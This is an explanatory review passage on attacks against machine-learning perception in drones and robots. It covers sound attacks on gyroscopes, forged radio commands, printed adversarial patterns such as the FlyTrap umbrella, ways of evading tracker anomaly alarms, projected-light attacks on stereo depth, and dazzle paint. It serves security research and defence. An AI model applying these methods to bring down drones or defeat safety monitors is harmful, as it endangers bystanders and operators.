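# Security and privacy of drones and robots that rely on machine learning

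## How drones and robots sense, decide and act, and who might attack them

Drones and service robots are cyber-physical systems, meaning that their software reads sensors and moves things in the physical world. Companies fly small drones to inspect infrastructure, survey land and deliver packages, and many households own a robot that vacuums the floor. Engineers wrote much of the software in these machines by hand, but a growing part consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned component can pick out a dog on a lawn, a task for which nobody has written good rules. It can also err on images that would not confuse a person, and an attacker can search for such images. Research on the security and privacy of drones and robots therefore combines the older field of computer security, which covers radio links, passwords and software updates, with adversarial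 machine learning, the study of how people make trained models fail and how to prevent it.

### One delivery and one errand

Neupane, Mitra and colleagues (2023), in *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics*, describe the usual design of a robot as a cycle with three layers. Perception turns sensor readings into facts, such as the location of an obstacle. Planning turns those facts and a map into waypoints, and control turns waypoints into motor commands. The resulting movement changes the camera's next image, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop, and it matters for security because an attack that works on a single photograph may weaken or grow stronger once the machine moves in response.

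Amazon's delivery drone, for example, flies pre-planned missions. According to Amazon, its software builds a detailed model of the operating area before a flight and draws flight paths around the buildings, bridges and power lines in it. An operator then follows the mission from a control room behind the launch pad. In 2019, Amazon said the drone used multi-view stereo vision, which computes distance by geometry from several images, for chimneys and other static objects. It used machine-learning models for moving objects such as paragliders and helicopters. Over the customer's yard, it ran stereo vision in parallel with models trained to detect people and animals from above. Amazon says the later MK30 drone also combines trained perception with a redundant navigation and control system.

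Later steps in the cycle mostly don't use machine learning. In PX4, an open-source autopilot, an estimator combines sensor readings into the vehicle's current state, including its tilt. A controller compares that state with the desired one and computes a correction, and a mixer converts the correction into commands for the individual motors. Most drivers for the inertial measurement unit, the chip that holds the gyroscopes and accelerometers, sample it 1,000 times a second and pass on results 250 times a second. The estimator is commonly an extended Kalman filter, a statistical method that weights each sensor by its expected error. The controller is commonly a PID loop, which adds up three terms: one for the present error, one for the accumulated error and one for how fast the error is changing. Engineers write both by hand. Hegre and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and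 Technology built a neural network that replaces PX4's PID controllers and runs on the flight controller's own small processor. Dronecode, the foundation behind PX4, presents it as a research advance, and PID remains the usual choice.

Suppose a home robot with an arm is asked to bring a cup from the kitchen. Its cameras and depth sensor feed a neural network that marks where the cup and the chairs are. The robot builds a map as it drives and locates itself in that map, a method called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). A search algorithm such as A* finds a route, and a short-range routine steers around anyone who steps in the way. Engineers can write both by hand, though Neupane and colleagues also list several trained replacements. The arm then has to grasp the cup, a task where training has gone further than in small drones. Researchers have used reinforcement learning, or learning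 by trial and reward, to teach arms to grasp objects, stack blocks and screw caps onto bottles. Some newer robots merge most of the cycle into one vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

| Step | Delivery drone | Home robot | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, satellite receiver, gyroscope, accelerometer | Cameras, depth sensor, microphone | Hardware with hand-written drivers |
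| Perception | People, animals and aircraft in view | Cups, furniture, people | Learned, sometimes beside geometric methods |
| Position estimate | Kalman filter over several sensors | SLAM | Mostly hand-written |
| Plan | Route around known obstacles | Route across the room, meaning of the request | Routes mostly hand-written, language learned |
| Motor control | PID | PID for wheels, often a trained policy for the arm | Hand-written in drones, mixed in robots |
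| Network link | Radio or cellular link to a ground station | Home Wi-Fi to an app and the maker's servers | Hand-written |

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri report in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that neural networks now frequently supplement or replace PID controllers. That description fits self-driving cars and robot arms better than it fits a small drone running PX4. But in all of these systems, as they warn, when a vision model feeds planning and control with little human oversight, its mistakes affect those stages too.

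### What an attacker wants, knows and can reach

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, a claim that somebody "hacked a drone" means little, because the attacker might be a stranger standing nearby or a technician who has opened the casing.

Security engineers usually describe an attacker's goal by the property it violates. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, use the traditional three: confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a drone or robot, confidentiality means that only authorised people can read what the machine records and stores, including video, maps of a home, flight logs and the trained model itself. Integrity means that sensor readings, commands and software are genuine and unaltered, so that the machine moves as its owner intended. Availability means that the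 machine works when someone needs it. A drone that loses availability in flight has to come down somehow, and the standard fallbacks are not always safe. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, point out that many drones respond to a lost satellite signal by trying to return home, which itself requires a satellite position.

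Privacy, unlike security, concerns whether others collect and use data about people in ways those people would accept. A home robot that sends well-encrypted video to its manufacturer can invade a guest's privacy even without an intruder. Conversely, an attacker can breach security by stopping a drone's motors without learning anything about anyone. The terms sometimes overlap. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to the OECD's summary, the goals are to violate availability, integrity or privacy, where "privacy" means roughly what drone engineers call confidentiality.

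An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from complete, in a white-box attack, to only what they can observe of its outputs or behaviour, in a black-box attack.

Attackers vary widely in the access they have. Someone who can only stand near a drone can still hold up a printed object, and one research team used a patterned umbrella to draw tracking drones closer. An attacker within radio range can drown out a signal (jamming) or replace it with a false one (spoofing). Small drones mostly take commands in the 2.4 GHz and 5 GHz bands that Wi-Fi also uses, so the equipment is easy to find, and civilian satellite navigation can be both jammed and spoofed. An attacker on the network can be in another country, and might steal the credentials for a cloud service or tamper with the weather and traffic data that a drone downloads. The supply chain gives the earliest access. *A Comprehensive Survey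 of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) includes tampering with parts and software during production and distribution, and notes that it may be hard to detect once the drone is on a mission. Learned components can also be tampered with early, through their training data. An attacker who can reach that data can corrupt it (poisoning) or use it to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off later.

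### Three ways to bring down one drone

An attacker could crash the same drone with a sound, a forged command or a printed pattern.

The sound attack targets the gyroscope, which measures how fast the drone is rotating. A gyroscope contains a tiny mass that vibrates on springs. Rotation deflects the mass, and the chip measures the deflection. Sound at the right frequency makes the mass resonate, which produces false rotation readings. For the 2015 paper *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, Son, Shin and colleagues played single tones from 100 Hz to 30 kHz at 15 gyroscope models from 10 cm away, and seven resonated. The team then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and fixed a small Bluetooth speaker 10 cm above the sensor. One drone, whose gyroscope resonated at about 8,200 Hz on all three axes, lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. The other kept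 flying; its gyroscope resonated only on the axis that tracks compass heading, which an onboard magnetometer also measured.

The drone dropped because the PID loop in its flight software used the raw gyroscope output without checking or filtering it, which made the rotor commands swing between their minimum and maximum values. In a software simulation by Son and colleagues, 37% of the recorded disturbance was enough to produce the largest possible swing in every rotor. From that, they calculated that an attacker could stand up to 37.58 metres away with a loudspeaker that produces 140 decibels at one metre. Unlike the 20 crashes, this range was not tested in flight.

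*Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) later explained more exactly why such drones fall. The autopilot samples the gyroscope far too slowly to capture a tone of several thousand hertz, so the tone shows up as a slow wobble. At 250 samples a second, a disturbance of 5,040 Hz looks like one of 40 Hz, because 5,040 − 20 × 250 = 40. A low-pass filter removes less of this false signal than it should, because the sampling intervals are slightly irregular. This jitter spreads the disturbance across many frequencies, including some that the controller needs and the filter lets through. Of the older remedies, shielding the sensor can make it overheat, and randomising the sampling times makes the readings harder to steer but the drone easier to crash. As a defence, Jeong and colleagues trained a neural network to recover the true readings from the noisy ones without help from any other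 sensor. They developed it largely in simulation.

An attacker can forge commands to a drone without physically interfering with it. Sharifi and colleagues describe work by Rodday and others, who found a drone whose Wi-Fi link used WEP, an encryption scheme that is easy to break. They could intercept the connection between the operator and the drone and inject their own control commands. Conventional defenses against this attack are a modern cipher and an authentication code on each message, which lets the drone reject commands from unauthorized senders.

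An attacker can target the vision model with a printed pattern. On the ground, the pattern might keep the drone from recognizing a landing pad correctly, which Sharifi and colleagues list among the causes of unsafe landing approaches. On a shirt, it might hide the wearer from the detector meant to stop the drone from descending onto people. Amazon's use of stereo vision alongside a trained detector looks like a sensible precaution, since it should still register the wearer's shape as an obstacle if the pattern defeats the detector.

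Of these three attacks, only the pattern needs a learned component. The sound and the command would crash even a drone with no trained model on board. Labeling every incident with a modern robot "AI security" can obscure this difference, so it helps to ask in each case whether the learned component was the way in, made the harm worse, or was what the attacker took, as when someone copies a trained model off a device. The answers affect who can fix the problem, because a broken cipher and a vision model fooled by a patterned shirt need different fixes.

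*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) uses sound to attack a drone's gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps its camera steady. The sound causes false readings in the gimbal's own gyroscope, so the gimbal compensates for motion that is not there and the camera drifts. Shifting the phase of the tone by half a cycle whenever the camera drifted the wrong way kept the view moving in one direction, until the drone's tracking software lost the person it was following and locked onto someone else.

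The threat model is unusually explicit. The attacker wants the drone's tracker to switch from its true target to one the attacker has chosen, and to stay on it. The attacker owns an identical gimbal and has measured its response to sound, but knows nothing about the tracking software and uses a stand-in for it. The main version of the attack requires demanding access. The attacker has attached a small sound source and a motion sensor to the drone beforehand, perhaps while posing as a maintenance technician, and can watch the whole scene with cameras or other sensors. The scene contains only the two candidate targets. Under those conditions, the attack disrupted tracking in 93.6% of simulated trials, with two commercial gimbals and five trackers, and in 95.5% of real-world trials against a commercial drone on the bench and in flight.

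These percentages are attack success rates, the share of trials in which the attacker reached the stated goal, so the goal needs checking each time. In the 93.6% figure, the tracker switched to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials and only lost the right one in 18.6%. By the test above, the attacker got in through an ordinary sensor. The tracker made the harm worse because it turned a shaky picture into pursuit of the wrong person. It is less clear that training was to blame, because the attack exploits the assumption that objects move smoothly between frames, which trackers built on older signal-processing methods also make.

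### How an adversarial pattern works

An adversarial example is an input computed to make a model make a mistake. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce its error on fixed inputs, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the error.

Early versions altered a digital photograph by amounts too small to notice, and they were fragile. A change in camera angle was often enough to undo them, which would make them useless against a machine that flies. In 2017 Athalye and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimising over many views at once, a method they named Expectation Over Transformation. For a printed pattern, the general form is

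$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\, L\big(f(t(x,\delta)),\, y\big) \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a scene, $\delta$ is the pattern placed in it, and $t$ is one set of viewing conditions drawn from a range $T$ of distances, angles and lighting. $f$ is the model, $y$ is the correct answer, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker wants the pattern that makes the model's error as large as possible on average over all the conditions in which a camera might capture it. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the program draws a few random conditions at each step, calculates which small change to the pattern would raise the error under them, makes the change and repeats.

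Athalye and colleagues altered objects so that a model would assign them a chosen wrong class. They maximised the probability of that class while keeping each object close to its original appearance, and they printed three-dimensional objects that stayed adversarial as the viewpoint changed. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown and colleagues, 2017) instead used a conspicuous printed image, which worked in any scene and almost anywhere in view because the model reacted to it more strongly than to everything else in the picture. Both projects attacked classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Drones more often need detectors, which locate several objects at once. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how later researchers extended the method to a widely used detector by averaging over the image regions it examines.

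All of this assumes white-box access, because the program needs the gradient, which shows how changing each pixel raises or lowers the error. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient from the model's answers to many slightly different inputs, a procedure that *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library for such experiments, includes. This suits an online service better than a passing drone, which the attacker can't query thousands of times. The attacker can also compute the pattern on a model they have and hope that it works on the target too, which researchers call transfer. Brown and colleagues made transfer more likely by computing a patch against several models together, and the stand-in tracker in *Banshee* relies on the same idea.

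A pattern must also work when printed and used outdoors. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists the gap between digital optimisation and physical use as a persistent difficulty. The size of this gap depends largely on the choice of $T$. For example, a pattern optimised for a camera at head height may not work from 40 metres up. Sharifi and colleagues report success rates above 80% for printed patches against drone vision when researchers included altitude, viewing angle and lighting in $T$.

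Each defence has a drawback. Adversarial training adds attack images to the training data, which takes a lot of computation and often makes the model somewhat worse on ordinary images. Blurring or compressing the input takes little computation, but fog, shadow and lens flare can look like an attack and set off false alarms. Software that finds a suspicious patch and paints over it cut attack success by about 30% in one study that Sharifi and colleagues cite. Checking the camera against lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is harder to fool, but many inexpensive drones carry only a camera.

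### What the surveys cover

There are many overviews of this subject. Shrestha and colleagues searched three technical databases, found 25,390 articles from a ten-year period and analysed 547 in depth, ranking attacks by likelihood and severity across the phases of a flight. Rout and Kumar focus on off-the-shelf civilian drones and how a regulator could enforce flight restrictions. *Artificial Intelligence Methods for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cybersecurity* (Kacem and Benjamin, 2026) reviews trained models as a means of defence. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues classified 237 papers, 158 on computer vision in general and only 79 specifically on autonomous systems.

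It is harder to say how much of the evidence comes from simulation. Sharifi and colleagues give no percentage, but they judge that researchers have tested most defences against physical visual attacks only in simulation or in controlled laboratories, and few on actual small drones. There are good reasons for this. Son and colleagues had to deal with broken drone arms and recalibrate their drone after each crash, and Jeong and colleagues built their simulated testbed partly to avoid such damage. The drawback is that standard image collections such as ImageNet and COCO do not reflect vibration, motion blur from the drone's own flight or limits on battery power.

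Sharifi and colleagues also find that current work mostly measures whether a detector or tracker erred, without following the error through the autopilot to the flight path. A patch that fools a detector in 80% of images might crash the drone almost every time if one missed obstacle is enough, or have no effect if the detector gets the next few frames right before the drone has moved a metre.

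## A printed umbrella that draws tracking drones closer

Many consumer drones can follow a person without a pilot steering them. The owner selects someone on the controller's screen, and the drone keeps that person in view at a steady distance. People use the feature to film themselves, police forces and border agencies use it for surveillance, and stalkers can use it too. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) showed that a person being followed can make the drone fly towards them by opening a printed umbrella. The team, at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference.

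Most earlier attacks on trackers tried to make the software lose its target. In a recent example, *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026) used small digital changes to the video to make a drone tracker's box drift off the target and never return. This attack requires access to the drone's image stream, and an operator who notices the drift can select the target again. Drawing the drone too close can do more lasting harm. Xie and colleagues set three goals for how close to draw it. Within 9 metres, someone can catch the drone with a net gun. Within about 6 metres, short-range attacks on its sensors become practical, and within half a metre, the person can knock it down with the umbrella.

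The attacker in this threat model is the person being followed, who has an umbrella and can see the drone. In the white-box version, the attacker also knows exactly which tracking model the drone runs, perhaps because they bought the same product and reverse-engineered it.

### How the drone keeps its distance

The learned component is a single-object tracker. When the user selects a person, the software stores that part of the picture as the template frame. Each later image is a search frame, in which a neural network searches for the best match to the template. The network proposes many boxes, each with a confidence score, and the tracker outputs the highest-scoring one. It searches only the area around the previous box, so an error in one frame affects where it searches in the next.

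A hand-written controller then uses the box to steer the drone. It rotates the drone, shifts it sideways or changes its height to keep the box in the centre of the picture, and moves it forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size. This design is popular because it needs only one camera. Its weakness is that the drone uses the size of the box as a substitute for measuring its distance from the person.

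### Half the size, half the distance

In a pinhole camera, the simplest model of a lens, an object's size in the picture is

$$p = \frac{f s}{d}$$

where $s$ is the object's real size, $d$ is its distance, $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $p$ is the object's size in pixels. Suppose $f$ is 1,000 pixels and the drone is following a person 1.7 metres tall from 12 metres away. The person is about 142 pixels tall in the picture, and the controller will try to hold the box at that height.

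The person now opens the umbrella, and the tracker draws its box around a part of the pattern only 0.85 metres tall. The box shrinks to 71 pixels, the same size as for a person 24 metres away. The controller, which is working correctly, sends the drone forward to catch up, and the box returns to 142 pixels when the drone is 6 metres from the umbrella.

Xie and colleagues state the general result as a theorem. If $d_0$ is the starting distance, $r$ the size of the false box relative to the umbrella and $\lambda$ the size of the umbrella relative to the person, the drone settles at

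$$d = \lambda\, r\, d_0$$

The paper uses "size" inconsistently. It defines $r$ and $\lambda$ as ratios of areas, but its proof starts from the pinhole formula and uses lengths throughout. The theorem is correct for lengths. For areas, the formula should be $d = d_0\sqrt{\lambda r}$, because an object's area in the picture falls with the square of its distance. If $\lambda$ is 1, a box with half the area brings a drone from 12 metres to about 8.5 metres. Bringing it to 6 metres takes a box with half the height and half the width, which has a quarter of the area.

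This matters for the tests on recorded video, which used area thresholds. The paper says a ratio of 0.5 would halve the tracking distance, but this overstates the effect when the ratio compares areas. The later physical tests are unaffected because the team measured the distance directly.

### A pattern for the whole approach

An ordinary adversarial pattern draws the drone only part of the way in. If the tracker always locks onto the same patch of the umbrella, the drone flies forward until that patch fills the original box, then hovers. To draw the drone all the way in, the pattern must make the false box keep shrinking relative to the umbrella as the drone approaches.

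The team's solution, progressive distance-pulling, simulates the drone's approach while computing the pattern. The program takes a recorded view, works out what the camera would see from successively shorter distances, and searches for one pattern that produces a small box at all of them. It also varies the umbrella's tilt, rotation and lighting, using the Expectation Over Transformation method described earlier. Without the simulated approach, a pattern computed against MixFormer, a transformer-based tracker, resembled a standing person. The progressive version was a series of repeated structures, giving the tracker smaller regions to lock onto as finer detail becomes visible.

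In recordings of printed umbrellas made with a 4K phone camera, the box covered a smaller share of the umbrella at shorter distances with the progressive patterns, as expected, while the share stayed about the same with the ordinary ones. The effect held at 20 metres, roughly the limit for following a person with current consumer drones, and some umbrellas still worked at 30 or 40 metres. In simulation, the pattern still worked with pointing errors of about 10 degrees but lost much of its effect at 30 degrees.

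### Tests on video and on the ground

For the digital tests, the team filmed four people on grass, in car parks, on bare ground and on a road, then digitally added the patterns to the footage. They tested MixFormer and three versions of an older tracker called SiamRPN. A frame counted as a success if the false box was small enough, lay entirely within the umbrella and had a high enough confidence score. The reported figure averages results over a range of strict and lenient thresholds, so it isn't the share of drones that an attacker would catch.

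On that measure, the progressive patterns scored 53.6%, compared with 36.0% for a photograph of the tracked person printed on the umbrella and 33.9% for patterns computed without the simulated approach. The progressive patterns had a clearer advantage over the photograph in a place absent from the training videos, where they scored 61.8% against 27.3%. When the person was unfamiliar too, the scores fell to 34.0% and 12.6%. The test with a familiar person in an unfamiliar place is more relevant to somebody preparing an umbrella in advance, because people generally know what they look like but not where a drone will find them.

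The white-box physical tests had a 100% success rate, but the drone wasn't flying. The team built a drone with its own tracker and controller, and for safety an experimenter carried it by hand towards the umbrella until the tracker's box returned to its original size. The tests therefore checked the geometry and the tracker's response to real images, but not the effects of wind, delay, overshoot or any safety checks in the flight software.

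The seven starting distances were between 6 and 12 metres, which also made one of the goals easy, because some trials began inside the 9-metre range that counted as a capture. The half-metre goal is much more informative. Both progressive umbrellas, one for MixFormer and one for a SiamRPN tracker, brought the drone within half a metre from every starting distance. None of the ordinary patterns ever did, although almost all of them brought it within 6 metres. This is good evidence that the simulated approach works as the team intended, at least when the attacker knows the tracker.

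### Ten flights each on three products

The team then flew three commercial drones whose software they could not inspect. Each made ten flights.

| Product | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already inside | Already inside | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already inside | Already inside | 80% |

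Six successes in ten flights give only a rough estimate, compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%. But the flights do show that products on sale have this weakness. In one flight, the Mini's controller screen showed the green tracking box jump to a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flew forward at 5 metres a second while descending at 2.5 metres a second. The team also caught a Mini with a net gun after the umbrella had drawn it in.

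A plain black umbrella caused no reaction from any of the three products in ten repeated tests, so hiding the person was not enough. Brightness doesn't explain the result either, because another umbrella with a similar distribution of light and dark failed on all three. The umbrella that worked was the one that resembled a standing person, but the paper reports no flights of these products with an ordinary printed photograph, so it is hard to say how much the optimisation contributed.

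Only that one umbrella worked on the products, and its pattern was an ordinary one, computed against MixFormer without the simulated approach. Ordinary patterns had also transferred better in tests among the four open trackers. On trackers other than the one they were made for, they reached an average score of 13.1%, compared with 4.0% for progressive patterns. The best single pattern, the human-like one, averaged 18.2%. So progressive patterns can pull a drone all the way in but depend heavily on knowing the model, while ordinary patterns transfer better but tend to draw the drone only partway.

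Xie and colleagues suspect that the Neo and the HoverAir crashed because these two very light drones lack a check on the tracker's state that the Mini performs, and chase the shrunken target too fast to stop. Starting from 2 metres, they have little room for error. This is a plausible guess about closed software, as is the team's suggestion that the attack transferred because patterns computed against transformers tend to carry over better. Li and colleagues, who built the sound attack on camera gimbals, note that transformer trackers often need too much computation for a small drone, so the products may well run something quite different from MixFormer.

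The team reported the problem to the manufacturers. They also surveyed 200 people in the United States about the umbrella's appearance. Of these, 158 saw nothing abnormal about using an umbrella on a dry day, and 10 picked FlyTrap as the most suspicious of nine designs.

### Alarms that look for inconsistency

A false bounding box may be detectable if it has the wrong proportions for a person, jumps between frames or doesn't match a second model's output for the same image. Researchers have built several methods that check for such signs, mostly for self-driving cars, and Xie and colleagues tested three of them.

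They also built a version of the attack meant to evade such alarms. The program that computes the pattern makes the false box keep a person's proportions and shrink gradually, as it would if someone were walking away. If the alarm uses other models, the pattern must fool those too. The pattern can meet all these requirements because the umbrella is a large surface that the attacker controls completely.

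PercepGuard uses the last ten boxes to classify the object by how its box moves and changes shape. It raises an alarm if the result is not "pedestrian". It caught 60.7% of the unconstrained attacks but only 2.8% of the constrained ones. In normal tracking, it raised false alarms 0.7% of the time.

VOGUES is harder to fool because it checks the tracker's output against a separate object detector and a model of human poses. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4% under the constrained attack. A plain umbrella set off the alarm 66.3% of the time, so an operator who tuned VOGUES to ignore umbrellas would probably also miss the attack. One reason for caution about these figures is that VOGUES was designed for tracking several objects at once, and its developers had not released the pose-checking model, so Xie and colleagues had to train a replacement. Another is that, for one of the four trackers,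 the constrained attack still triggered slightly more alarms than the plain umbrella.

The third alarm, VisionGuard, compares the drone's motion with a prediction based on its recent motion. In a flight simulator, it missed the attack at every threshold tested, even those that caused false alarms during normal tracking. It failed because a drone smoothly approaching an umbrella moves in much the same way as one smoothly following a person who walks away. This test was much smaller than the other two, covering only movement along a single line and one attack sequence of about 130 frames.

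Evading the alarms weakened the attack only a little. Against the MixFormer tracker, the attack score dropped from 78.7% to 76.8% with the constraint for evading PercepGuard and to 69.4% with the one for VOGUES. But these were digital tests in which the attacker had full knowledge of the tracker and the alarm. Nobody has shown an umbrella that both evades an alarm and works on a commercial drone.

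Other standard defences are poorly suited to trackers. Adversarial training and mathematical guarantees of robustness exist mainly for classifiers, and Xie and colleagues knew of no version for single-object trackers. One method cleans up a tracker's input, but it repeatedly computes gradients during flight, which could slow the tracker enough that it loses its target even without an attack.

### Measuring the distance another way

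All three alarms work from the tracker's output or its consequences. A more direct defence is to measure the distance without using the box. If a rangefinder reads 12 metres while the box implies 24, one of them is wrong, and the drone can stop and hand control to its operator. The paper did not test this, but the attack relies on the absence of such a check. The tracker makes the first error, and the hand-written controller then causes a collision because it relies on a single measurement.

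Some drones could roughly check their distance from a person without new hardware. A drone that knows its height above flat ground and the angle at which its camera points down at the person's feet can calculate the distance by trigonometry. At a height of 6 metres and an angle of 30 degrees, the distance is 6 / sin 30° = 12 metres. This calculation does not depend on the size of the tracker's box. It is less accurate on slopes and nearly useless for a drone hovering at head height.

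A minimum-distance rule is simpler still. Whatever the tracker's output, the drone does not fly within a set distance of anything its distance sensor detects. A limit of 3 metres would prevent collisions with a drone like the Mini, but a person with a net gun could still catch it from 9 metres. For small drones that normally fly 2 metres from their owner, the limit has to be shorter and the reaction faster, since a drone flying at 5 metres a second covers 1.5 metres in 0.3 seconds.

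The measurement has to be independent of the camera image that the attacker controls. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) showed in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* that training a network to estimate the person's position directly would not be enough. They targeted a palm-sized drone whose network used a small greyscale image to estimate the person's position in three dimensions and the direction they were facing. The attacker, who knew the network, flew a second drone carrying printed patches in front of the camera. Each patch, shown at the right place in the image, made the network output a position that the attacker had chosen. In real flights, the attacker led the first drone away from the person it was supposed to follow by moving the second drone and turning it to show a different patch.

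### Attacks on camera-based distance estimates

Stereo cameras are an obvious candidate for the independent measurement, since many high-end drones already carry them to avoid obstacles. They work by triangulation. The software finds the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted between them, a quantity called the disparity. The distance is

$$z = \frac{f b}{x_L - x_R}$$

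where $b$ is the separation between the two lenses, and $x_L$ and $x_R$ are the point's horizontal positions in the two images. With lenses 12 centimetres apart and a focal length of 700 pixels, a shift of 7 pixels means 12 metres, and a shift of 84 pixels means 1 metre. Everything depends on matching the right points.

In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) attacked that matching step with two projectors placed a metre apart. They aimed one at each lens, so that a different light was brightest in each image. The software matched the two bright spots as a single object and calculated a false distance. A variant used the green spots that appear when strong light reflects inside a lens. The attacker needed neither access to the drone nor knowledge of its software.

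The team tested this attack on a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 and produced false distances from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day. At night, the attack could trigger the drone's obstacle avoidance from up to 13 metres away. In flight, the drone braked with no obstacle ahead and did not move forward even while the pilot pushed the throttle. When the drone was tracking a person, two bright torches about 7 metres away made it drift off course. The drone flew at 1 metre a second and at a height of 2 to 3 metres in these tests, and the attack could fail at higher speeds, at greater heights or in light above 4,000 lux, which is far dimmer than direct sun.

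Zhou and colleagues inserted similar bright patches into stereo images and fooled two classic hand-written matching algorithms as well as three neural networks, so this weakness does not come from training. Adding a second sensor does not necessarily help. When they attacked a depth camera that combines stereo matching with a projected infrared pattern, the false obstacle remained, probably because the projectors used in the attack washed out the infrared light. They expected lidar to be harder to fool but did not test it.

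For a drone with a minimum-distance rule, a false obstacle nearby is mostly a nuisance, because it makes the drone stop. It is worse if an obstacle seems farther away than it is. At night, one arrangement of the lights made projectors 7 metres away register as an obstacle 12 to 16 metres away. An attacker could in principle combine this with the umbrella, but would have to keep two lights aimed at a moving drone while holding the umbrella.

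Research on learned distance estimates has focused on cars. A single camera can't triangulate, so a network must infer distance from cues such as outlines, shading and where an object meets the ground. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) showed that one or two deliberate scratches on a camera's cover can distort those cues. The scratches have little effect until a bright light, such as a headlight, hits them and creates a streak across the image. On recorded driving scenes, the streak made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. The team also measured substantial errors with real scratched covers and a parked or approaching car.

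A second camera does not rule out such attacks. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), Zhao, Huai and colleagues covered a whole vehicle with a pattern that made learned stereo models place it as far away as the background. In a driving simulator, the car behind it crashed in 62% to 76% of runs, depending on the stereo model, but never when the car in front had normal paint. Their physical test used a 1:30 scale model and two phones as the stereo camera.

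Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, tested their attack on a 1:12 scale model of a room rather than on a car or drone. They projected coloured light onto the furniture until parts of it vanished from the estimated depth map. The attack worked on Depth Anything v2, a much newer model than their other target. But the search used the model's output to adjust the light over up to 1,700 rounds of about 32 projections each, so it suits a laboratory or a fixed camera in a warehouse much better than a passing drone.

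| Attack | What it misleads | Where the team tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Projected light, Zhou and colleagues | Stereo matching, hand-written or learned | Flying drone, two stereo cameras, simulation |
| Patches on a second drone, Hanfeld and colleagues | Learned position of a person | Flying palm-sized drone |
| Scratched lens cover, He and colleagues | Learned single-camera distance | Driving images, cameras on a tripod facing a car |
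| Patterned vehicle, Zhao and colleagues | Learned stereo distance | Driving simulator, 1:30 model car |
| Light on furniture, Kusakabe and colleagues | Learned single-camera distance | 1:12 model room |

The results for cars may not carry over to drones. A car's camera sees other vehicles from a fairly constant height and angle, and He and colleagues relied on targets appearing in roughly the same part of the image. A drone tilts, climbs and looks down, so its view is less regular.

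### Use in self-defence

Xie and colleagues point out that the person attacking the drone need not be a criminal. They cite a news report about a man charged with stalking after he allegedly used a drone to follow a woman. Someone in her position usually can't tell who is flying the drone. Making it lose track of her would help only until the pilot selected her again, but catching it would give her or the police flight logs that might identify the pilot. The umbrella would equally help a suspect bring down a police drone, and if the manufacturer fixed the flaw, neither the suspect nor the woman could use it.

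The umbrella is still unreliable protection. It needs a pattern that works on the particular drone, and against the Mini it failed to bring the drone within net range in four flights out of ten. Even when it works, it may endanger the person holding it, because the drone may fly towards them at speed. Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar use for their projected light, which could push a spying drone away from private property or shake it so that it can't take clear pictures. The light leaves the drone undamaged, whereas a powerful laser can destroy a camera's sensor and lead to a legal dispute.

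## Striped trucks and the target recognition of attack drones

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks in bold black-and-white stripes began to circulate online. United24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* cites a report of 30 May by the news site Defense Express about a striped KamAZ truck. Two days later, Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described KamAZ and Ural trucks with two kinds of pattern, roughly straight stripes and leaf-like swirls. Both covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels. The name "dazzle" comes from a paint scheme that the British navy adopted in 1917 to make it harder for U-boat crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

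The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Ukraine had recently stepped up drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The drones include the US-made Hornet, a polystyrene aircraft that reportedly costs $6,000. Its operator selects an object, which the software may already have flagged, and the drone flies into it. Observers inferred that the stripes were meant to confuse such software, but the reports quote no Russian official on their purpose.

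In this threat model, the attackers are the people who paint the truck, because they are trying to make the drone's vision model fail. They control what the truck looks like, and there is no sign that they know anything about the vision model.

### Outside the training data

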